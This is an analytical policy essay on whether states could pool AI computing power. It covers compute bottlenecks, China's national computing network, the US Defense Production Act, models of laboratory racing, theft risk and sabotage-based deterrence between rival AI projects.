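Agents could make the supply of researchers grow much faster than the supply of chips for experiments. People disagree about how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

The available data don't settle whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, researchers and compute are substitutes, so a laboratory with more researchers can manage with less compute. In a version that accounts for the growing scale of leading AI models, they are complements, so a shortage of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers a laboratory has.

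Economists often describe such a relationship with a formula like this:

speed = (½C^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the compute for experiments and R is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 at today's level. The value of ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. With ρ = −0.2, even unlimited research labour makes progress only 2⁵, or 32, times as fast, in line with the ceiling of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

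This kind of bottleneck would make pooling chips more valuable. The next table compares a single firm with a project that has five times as much compute for experiments but the same research labour.

| Research labour, compared with today | Speed with one firm's compute | Speed with five firms' compute | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 6 | 18 | 3 times |
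| Unlimited | 32 | 160 | 5 times |

As agents make researchers plentiful, the supply of chips for experiments limits progress more, and a merged project has five times as many. Compute bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect the project with the most compute to stay ahead, though people usually raise them as a reason to doubt that AI progress will accelerate sharply. If agents can instead find good ideas with few experiments, each firm can get much of the benefit on its own chips. The formula leaves out the duplicated discoveries that Trammell describes, so it probably overstates the gain.

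Dean's forecast assumes that experiments are the bottleneck. In it, the leading company uses 35 percent of its compute for experiments by late 2027 and only 6 percent to run its AI researchers. Dean keeps that 6 percent share low because running more agents would leave too few chips to test their ideas.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also named two possible bottlenecks: compute for large experiments and the time experiments take to run. They expected AI to help more with small experiments, where writing the code is most of the work. But they weren't sure that many small experiments could replace a few large ones, since some methods work only at large scale. A merged project could run larger experiments than any separate firm, though it would still have to wait for the results.

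CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not enough to settle the disagreement about automated AI research.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI was doing a lot of work inside the leading companies by late 2026, but it wasn't clear that their research had become much faster. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole, a judgement based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed some human work. People also chose the research directions and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

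DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a modest acceleration could have begun without showing up clearly in the data.

Google's leaders described the same period more enthusiastically. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Vihan Jain leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next AI. He thinks this process speeds up when the team refining the model asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. These remarks can be consistent with the October report, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model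 while people and experiments still determine the overall pace. But the report gave measurements, and executives have a commercial reason to present their models as capable of improving themselves.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is stronger evidence that large teams of agents can work together, but mathematics suits them unusually well because a computer can check each step of a proof quickly and with certainty. Testing an idea for training a better model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a team of agents doing AI research cannot correct its mistakes nearly as fast.

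For an October report, the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, a government that took a year to merge its AI companies might miss the period when the merger would have helped most.

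## How far China has got in pooling its chips

A government can only gain from pooling if it can direct chips that other people own, and China has made the fullest attempt to do so. Its effort began before ChatGPT was released and covers both state and private data centres. So far it has catalogued a large amount of the country's computing power, but a national platform can assign only a much smaller amount to users.

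### From cheap electricity to a national network

The policy began partly as a way to save land and power. In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", which moves data processing from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheaper electricity. It has since set up eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, according to a Qiushi article by Liu Yunjie, translated by Ginger River Review. The hubs are part of the national integrated computing network, which the state planning agency started in 2021 to link computing centres across the country.

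*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes how American export controls led Chinese officials to see the network also as a way to get more from Chinese chips and stockpiled American ones. They hoped to have it running by 2025. Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026) reports that a new government roadmap in November 2026 still listed a unified national platform for monitoring and scheduling among the things to build by 2030.

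Planned spending grew in 2026. In April the leadership named computing as one of "six networks" for national investment, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. In June Bloomberg reported that the planning agency was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on linked data centres. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* says that state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, that government bonds and state funds would pay most of the cost, and that at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. The government would connect the centres into one network by 2028. NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid* adds that the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

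Officials and journalists have since given several other totals, which overlap and cannot be added together.

| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Linked data centres over five years | Draft plan reported by Bloomberg |
| At least 5 trillion yuan | The same centres and their power supply | The same report |
| 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) | Computing networks, 2026–2030 | Estimates cited by the planning agency in July |
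| 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) | Information infrastructure up to the end of 2030 | Industry ministry plan, September |

The draft plan would spend an average of about $59 billion a year. American technology giants planned to spend about 12 times as much on AI in 2026. The plan excludes private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese technology giants were spending $139 billion on AI, more than twice the plan's yearly average. Even if Beijing decided who used every chip bought under the plan, companies would probably still control most of the country's new compute.

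On October 9 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that made the computing network part of a broader programme for high-tech growth. The National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) lists 19 tasks. The network shares one of them with data property rights and a national blockchain network. Another covers AI, and much of it concerns using AI in traditional industries, cars, phones and robots.

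### How the scheduling platform works

Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen that built an early computing grid with Huawei. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he described the national network in three stages. The current stage puts computing resources into a shared database that updates in real time, and Gao said about 70 percent of the resources were already in it. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first within companies or between firms that agree to cooperate. Eventually jobs would move between providers without users knowing where they ran, but Gao thought this could take one or two decades.

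A database like this helps a customer find an idle chip, but the chip's owner still has to agree to run the customer's job, so the national service platform works as a marketplace. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, who offered about 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). It was also connecting the separate platforms of 31 provinces and regions. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes experiments with "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" meant to help small companies get compute.

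In a marketplace, buyers and providers decide who gets the chips. Official descriptions of the platform in China Daily don't mention any authority that can take chips from one user and give them to another. Governments can still influence who gets chips with subsidies, such as compute vouchers for companies. They also apply some pressure. MERICS found that the Beijing city government expected capable firms to share computing power, but MERICS doubted whether companies would set competition aside to do so.

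China also has several systems for scheduling jobs. Besides the marketplace, there is a trial platform described by the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy. There is also a separate "supercomputing internet" with its main centre in Zhengzhou, as well as Peng Cheng Laboratory's grid. MERICS warned that infighting between agencies could split up investment, as it had in earlier infrastructure programmes. Until these systems can exchange jobs freely, users of one may not be able to see chips that are available on another.

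### What the official figures count

The National Data Administration put China's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The trial platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities and could schedule 110,000 petaflops, according to Global Times (2026). If all 110,000 petaflops are AI capacity, that is about 7 percent of the national total. The figure doesn't show how much of that capacity the platform actually scheduled.

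The schedulable pool is equivalent to about 110,000 H100s if the agency counts 16-bit operations, or 55,000 if it counts 8-bit ones. Even the larger figure is little more than a third of the original Colossus data centre's capacity.

If Beijing had given all of this capacity to one laboratory, that laboratory would have had 7 percent of the country's AI compute, about the same share that the AI Futures Project estimates DeepSeek already had in 2024. It would have had trouble using the chips for one large training run, because they are probably spread over many sites.

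Gao's 70 percent and the agency's 7 percent aren't directly comparable, because his figure is from seven months later and refers to computing resources in general. But the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in difficulty, since an owner gives up very little by reporting to a database and much more by letting someone else assign work to its machines.

There is no newer public figure for schedulable capacity. If that capacity had stayed the same while the national total grew to 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, its share would have fallen to 5 percent. The separate supercomputing internet gained a large centre that summer. Global Times (2026) reported that the system's core node in Zhengzhou can offer outside users more than 100,000 AI cards, its largest single pool. The node is probably Sugon 8000, the machine shared by hundreds of kinds of computing task, because the city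 and the number of cards match. If the cards are about as powerful as the average Huawei chip in China, the node equals roughly 56,000 H100s, or 3 percent of the country's chips at the end of 2025.

The National Data Administration says its schedulable capacity is for the national economy, major scientific research and government services. People's Daily's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) gives examples of the wider network's customers. In Langfang, near Beijing, 36 data centres serve Huawei, the online retailer JD.com and other companies. In Hubei province, the Lichuan centre serves tourism businesses, local government and the space industry. A satellite company built a ground station next to the centre to process incoming data immediately. The Lichuan customers benefit from cheap or nearby compute, but they don't need 100,000 chips working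 on a single job.

### Idle centres and local ambitions

Many of the data centres the network is supposed to connect were poor investments. By 2024 China had launched more than 500 data-centre projects, and as much as 80 percent of the new capacity was reportedly idle by 2025, according to Asia Times (2025). Developers had equipped many western sites to train models, but demand moved towards inference, which often needs different hardware.

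Compute can be scarce while machines sit idle because the idle machines are often the wrong kind for current AI work. In November 2026 Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, complained that some centres backed by local governments had bought mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with new AI models. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that many older data centres were physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert.

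Study Times also helps to explain the industry ministry's figure of 71.4 percent utilisation, because it describes the same number as the occupancy rate of server racks. A full rack may hold ordinary servers or idle AI chips, so the figure doesn't show how busy China's AI chips are or how much useful compute better scheduling would recover. Low-end chips could run small inference jobs, but adding them to a pool would do little to help a laboratory train a frontier model.

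Local governments have had good reasons to build more AI computing centres than customers need. Provinces and cities have competed to become AI hubs since 2017 by offering research parks and generous subsidies, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres. A new centre brings a city investment and construction jobs before any lack of customers becomes obvious.

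Companies can build data centres in the same city without sharing their chips. Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, has attracted Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Apple. The city has fewer than 2 million people and plans for nearly 90 data centres, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that 22 computing projects in the city's high-tech zone alone employed nearly 30,000 construction workers in 2026. By August, Ulanqab had 190,000 petaflops of computing capacity, far more than the national platform could schedule at the end of 2025.

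When a centre fails to find customers, local state companies still have to pay for its upkeep and electricity. Local governments had 6.5 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2025. This debt had fallen by more than half in two years, but mainly because Beijing had been replacing it with official bonds.

When Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab on October 16, 2026, he said his biggest worry about the new industries was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then scatters, Newtalk reports. He also criticised places that competed blindly and ignored their own conditions. *Xi Focus* (2026), an English report of the visit by the state news agency Xinhua, omits the warning. In that report, Xi calls the network an important decision of the Central Committee and urges officials to finish its projects on schedule. The two accounts are compatible, since Xi can want the network without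 wanting every city to build part of it.

The October guidelines went further and threatened to hold officials responsible for major losses from blind investment, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. When MERICS wrote its study about two years earlier, the head of the National Data Administration had already urged local governments to avoid disorderly construction. If the central government has struggled for years to control where cities put their data centres, it may find it at least as hard to control who uses them.

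### The best chips are outside the network

Chinese AI developers have relied mainly on private money and chips they obtained themselves. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits private technology companies with most of the growth of Chinese AI and calls the government's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient. It doesn't measure how much compute this inefficiency wastes. RAND still expects state support to help the industry overall, because it adds money and trained people to a sector that is already strong.

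Moonshot's situation in November 2026 suggests that the network offers little to a frontier developer, even in an emergency where a working national pool could have helped. Moonshot, one of China's best AI laboratories, rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers, so the new American rule on overseas data centres threatened its main supply. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign compute. A person who knew its operations said that capacity available in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs.

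Some Chinese developers depend more than others on foreign data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Alibaba and Moonshot relied on them heavily, while others trained on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

The restricted Nvidia chips inside China are scattered too, and private companies don't hold all of them. Reuters found projects worth over $3 billion that involved such chips in more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. Some of the projects were only plans. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) says the buyers included local government ventures, regional cloud centres, state engineering groups and universities. Owners of smuggled chips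 also have a reason to keep them out of a national database, since Beijing has told companies to stop smuggling.

The state's purchasing rules make its data centres less attractive for training. Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Thubron notes in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* that it was unclear whether the rule applied everywhere. The draft 2 trillion yuan plan also favours Chinese chips. The chips that Beijing can direct most easily will therefore mostly be the kind that developers have been most reluctant to use for training.

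That reluctance may fade. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If DeepSeek succeeds, state-run centres full of Huawei hardware will become much more useful to a frontier project. Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance that leading Western developers get.

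Beijing has power over what private companies buy. In January 2026 it asked some of them to halt orders for Nvidia's H200, according to Newsmax's *China Tells Tech Firms to Halt Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). But stopping a purchase doesn't give the chips to anyone else, and the companies still choose their own replacements, as they did after Washington tightened its rules in November. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent might move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, including Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba planned to spend more on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and ByteDance planned to spend more on its own chips and on Huawei's and Cambricon's. If Beijing tried to merge the three companies' clusters, it would have to combine several more kinds of chip.

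### A utility or a frontier project?

On the day Xi visited Ulanqab, Qiushi published Liu's call for one national supercomputer. People who suspect that China is preparing a central AI project can cite this call as evidence. Liu treats computing power as a matter of national security and warns that an inefficient supply would hold back even national defence.

Liu's argument would support a public utility as well as it would a frontier project. His main comparison is with high-speed rail, which carries many passengers to different places, and he describes a network for both organisations and individuals. He admits that China has trouble sending data between east and west and using its western centres. On traditional networks, he writes, losing more than 0.5 percent of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1 percent cuts it almost to zero. Better links would help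 whether the network served one laboratory or thousands of businesses. His evidence that distant centres can train a model together is the 98 percent test, which probably used only 24 chips.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that general AI is a top priority for the Party and that state institutions, elite laboratories and companies are working towards it together. The city of Beijing and two ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020. In 2023 the city called for pooling compute across several clouds, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. The October 2026 guidelines also include a promise to use a "new nationwide system", the Party's term for state-led mobilisation, to speed up work on core technologies.

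This is good evidence of what Chinese leaders want, but a state can pursue general AI without choosing one developer. Jamestown's examples come from several provinces that run their own programmes. In Ulanqab, for example, a competition that drew more than 120 businesses accompanied the opening of a centre for using general AI in industry. Jamestown also says the Party treats frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as equally necessary. RAND finds less interest in a race to AGI and more in economic and industrial uses. The October guidelines fit either reading, since they also encourage companies to lead national research tasks.

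Around the time of China's annual political meetings in 2024, Zhang Yunquan, a scientist and member of the national advisory body, publicly called for something close to a central project. He complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had dispersed the country's compute, and wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. But the number of AI services kept growing, and by the end of 2025 companies had registered 748 generative AI services with the authorities, 446 of them that year. Many probably run on another company's model, so there are fewer developers than services, but the state was clearly not restricting the field to one developer.

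No known order from 2026 moved companies' chips to a single laboratory. On its own this is weak evidence that there was no such order, because Beijing could keep one secret, and Harithas expects it to hide its largest clusters. But the companies' behaviour also suggests that there was none. People close to Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance spoke to Reuters in late 2026 about lost foreign compute, delayed models and budget changes. The published accounts describe each company looking after its own supply, and none mentions giving chips to a rival.

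Beijing influences which foreign chips companies may buy, chooses the sites of the national hubs and pays for many of the data centres. It has used this influence mostly to expand domestic chipmaking and make compute cheaper and easier to find. Some analysts see mainly fierce competition, in which the government has little control over the leading developers. Their view fits the evidence on who uses the chips, but it underestimates the state's control over supply.

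For now, China is building a computing utility. Gao describes it that way, the platform sells to thousands of customers, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects the 2 trillion yuan plan to benefit the wider economy more than any private AI company. The November roadmap supports "orderly" development of clusters with more than 10,000 cards each, which points to many medium-sized sites. Its planned links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second would suit a utility of this kind, but a frontier training run across distant sites would need many of these links on the same route.

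The same network could later make a frontier project easier to start. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI capacity by 2030, and more than three quarters of that had yet to be built in June 2026. If state telecoms companies run most of the new centres, Beijing could reserve their chips for one developer without taking any from Alibaba or Tencent. But it would need a developer willing to train on Chinese hardware, and it would have to turn away many of the small businesses it says the network is for.

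## How a rival could answer

If China reserved most of its chips for one developer, the United States, which has far more chips, could pool its own in response. Either country could also try to steal the other's best model or sabotage its largest project.

### The larger country's reserve

If a country has total compute T and its leading project holds a share s of it, pooling everything would raise that project's compute from s × T to T, a gain of (1 − s) × T. The gain is greatest for a country with many chips and a low leading share, such as the United States. Suppose countries A and B have 100 and 25 units of compute, and each starts with 20 percent of it in its leading project. Pooling would raise A's leading project from 20 units to 100 and B's from 5 to 25.

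| | A's leading project | B's leading project | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools | 20 | 5 | 4 to 1 |
| B raises its leading share to 80% | 20 | 20 | none |
| A merges two of its five firms | 40 | 20 | 2 to 1 |
| A merges four of its five firms | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |

After pooling, B has only 5 units left to add, while A has 80. A can regain a two-to-one lead by merging two of its five firms. If both countries pool everything, A's lead is the ratio of their totals, whatever shares they began with.

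The estimates for the end of 2025 show a similar imbalance. OpenAI alone used about as much compute as China had within its borders, and the five leading American developers together used 3.4 times as much. Merging those five would not require taking chips from other American companies. At the usual growth rate of training compute, a 3.4-fold advantage amounts to a lead of nine to eleven months.

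### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president's main tool for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. In *AI 2027*, the president uses it to sell competitors' compute to the leading company, but the real Act is less suited to a merger. The text published by govinfo lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before any others. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary for national defence.

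The government regularly uses the priority power, including for software, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The president could use it to rent chips from a cloud company ahead of other customers. The allocation power might let the president reserve part of every cloud company's capacity for one developer. But the government has barely used that power since the Korean War, when it rationed copper and aluminium, except to redirect medical supplies during the covid-19 pandemic.

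The law also limits the president's control over civilian markets. According to FindLaw, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that meeting defence needs in any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so a president could probably justify the first finding, but the second would depend on how many chips the project needed.

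The government can more easily defend an order for something a company already sells than an order for something new. Under the regulations, a company can normally refuse to provide a service it doesn't perform. Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips, so they would struggle to use this exception. A company that keeps its chips for its own products would have a better case for refusing. An order to train a new model for the government would be even harder to defend. Rozenshtein expects courts to be sceptical when the government draws vast powers from ambiguous wording. Defying an order can bring criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order.

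Existing contracts are less of an obstacle. The US Code protects companies from damages for anything they do, or fail to do, in obeying an order under the Act. A start-up that lost its rented chips this way would be unlikely to recover its losses from the cloud company.

The Defense Production Act is better at moving chips than at creating a single project with one staff. Its priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't use it to send OpenAI's researchers to Google. The Act's early powers to seize property no longer exist, as *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* records. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order without authority from Congress. A full merger would therefore probably need a new law or the companies' consent.

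### The Act in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic to get an AI model rather than chips. On February 24 it gave the company until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By March 2 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Wittes and Rozenshtein discuss in *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

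Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour even if no court approves the order. Anthropic's resistance suggests such threats may not work on every company, and a company would have more reason to resist a demand for most of its chips.

Most of the Act's powers were set to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) has a clause that moves the date to December 11. The president signed the stopgap budget law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In early December, Representative Joe Courtney expected Congress to extend the stopgap into March, as reported in Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. That could also keep the Act's powers in force, but a government planning a merger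 would want a firmer legal basis than a series of short extensions.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The House bill would let the president use the priority powers only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would be a weak restraint on pooling, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

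### Partial routes to pooling

Washington could get some of the benefits of pooling without merging any companies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something like this in November 2024. It called for a programme like the Manhattan Project but proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI-related orders a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. AI projects could then get chips and electrical equipment before other buyers.

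The Genesis Mission mainly pools resources that the government already controls. President Trump's order of November 24, 2025 told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific data in a platform that researchers would use to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. Companies can take part, but the order doesn't require them to hand over their chips.

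The largest machine announced for the laboratories in 2025, Solstice at Argonne near Chicago, was planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. Solstice could help many scientists, but it would not substitute for merging the leading companies' compute.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the president could use the Defense Production Act to start a public cloud even if Congress refused to fund one. It wants a public cloud partly to increase competition in a market dominated by a few firms. The government would own more of the chips but use them to spread access, which is almost the opposite of giving them to one leading project.

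Some measures would increase the total number of chips instead of pooling them. An executive order in March 2026 let the Energy Department use Title I of the Act for energy contracts, and determinations on grid equipment and large energy projects followed in April, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed Special Compute Zones, where the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits. In return, AI companies would protect their technology from American adversaries. The government could also ask for priority use of their clusters in an emergency.

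Companies might pool some chips by agreement. Coordination between competitors can violate antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements with industry and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits.

Forecasters and AI policy specialists at one workshop were sceptical that the government could manage a large AI project itself, because private companies already lead the field and employ most of the talent. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, described the workshop in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He preferred a partnership like the American covid-19 vaccine programme, in which the government would coordinate compute and security while private laboratories did much of the research.

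### Why a merger might not widen the lead

An American merger could prompt China to merge its own projects, and Forethought thinks China might do so faster and more efficiently. In the example, if A pools everything first, its lead grows from 4:1 to 20:1. If B then pools everything too, the lead falls back to 4:1. Both countries end up with larger projects, but A has taken on the bureaucracy of a merger without increasing its original lead.

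China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off supplies from the chipmaker TSMC. The United States would keep the chips it already had but lose much of its future supply. Because the world's stock of AI chips is more than doubling each year, the lost supply could soon matter more than how the existing chips were organised.

Forethought cares about the size of the lead partly because a country with a long lead has time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. But if American leaders justify a merger as a way to beat China, they may find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

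Merging the companies would at least stop them racing one another. Forethought thinks this benefit could be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to examine their competitors' systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

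### How hard competing laboratories race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models how fast competing laboratories choose to develop AI. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory has its own stock of compute, which doubles every six months. The laboratory uses 5 percent of this compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research into more capable models. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the pace of progress.

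Faster research brings a laboratory's profits forward and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, such as leadership of the market. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a competitor by 2.5. But going faster also leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's profits. Each laboratory takes account of only its own share of that risk. It settles on the research share at which

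V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is the amount by which another month of delay would reduce the total risk, which is the sum of the danger in each month. N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, and κ, set at 0.075, measures how much arriving early helps win the prize. π, the prize's share of the industry's value, is one half when there are three laboratories.

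With three laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the risk by at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, a cut of 0.25 percent is enough, because no laboratory can get ahead by speeding up and the rule reflects the whole industry's risk.

| | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
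|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three laboratories | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four competing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

More laboratories make each one race harder, because each has more competitors to beat and bears a smaller part of the risk it creates.

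These results don't directly describe pooling, because Gan gives each laboratory the same compute however many there are. If three laboratories merged, the new one would have three times the compute. By Gan's formula, if it still spent half its compute on research, it would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. It could instead spend 17 percent of its compute on research, still finish in 18 months and have more compute for safety or customers. Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who keep the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more laboratories shifts them towards speed.

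A merged American project would still compete with China, and Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors. Two national projects of similar size would resemble the model's two competing laboratories more than laboratories under a common rule. An American merger might therefore reduce the pressure to race but wouldn't remove it.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points when the chance is 75 percent. The model also leaves out income from customers, and laboratories in it can't change their research share in response to who is ahead. In a version where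 each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of risk, research shares can fall as the number of laboratories grows, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits but set no limit on how fast they develop AI, so in the model they race as hard as before. If just one of the model's three laboratories slows down by adopting the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three followed the rule.

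### One target for spies, or several

A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help to protect them. But Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The government could improve security without a merger by helping each company or setting strict standards.

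Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. By this measure, a merged project would be safer if its own chance of theft was below 41 percent. But a method that works against one company may work against the others, so merging would reduce the risk by less than this suggests. A theft from the merged project would also probably give the spies a better model.

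Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to attack a merged one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to gain control through AI could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

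Under this kind of deterrence, pooling could both provoke an attack and make it easier. Country B has 20 of its 25 units in one project. If they are all at one site, B loses 80 percent of its compute when an attack closes that site for three months. If A's five firms each have a separate site, A loses only 20 percent when an attack closes one of the sites for the same period. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

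Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence mainly threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM may require a state to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the rival may not believe the threat. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but their effects are harder to predict.

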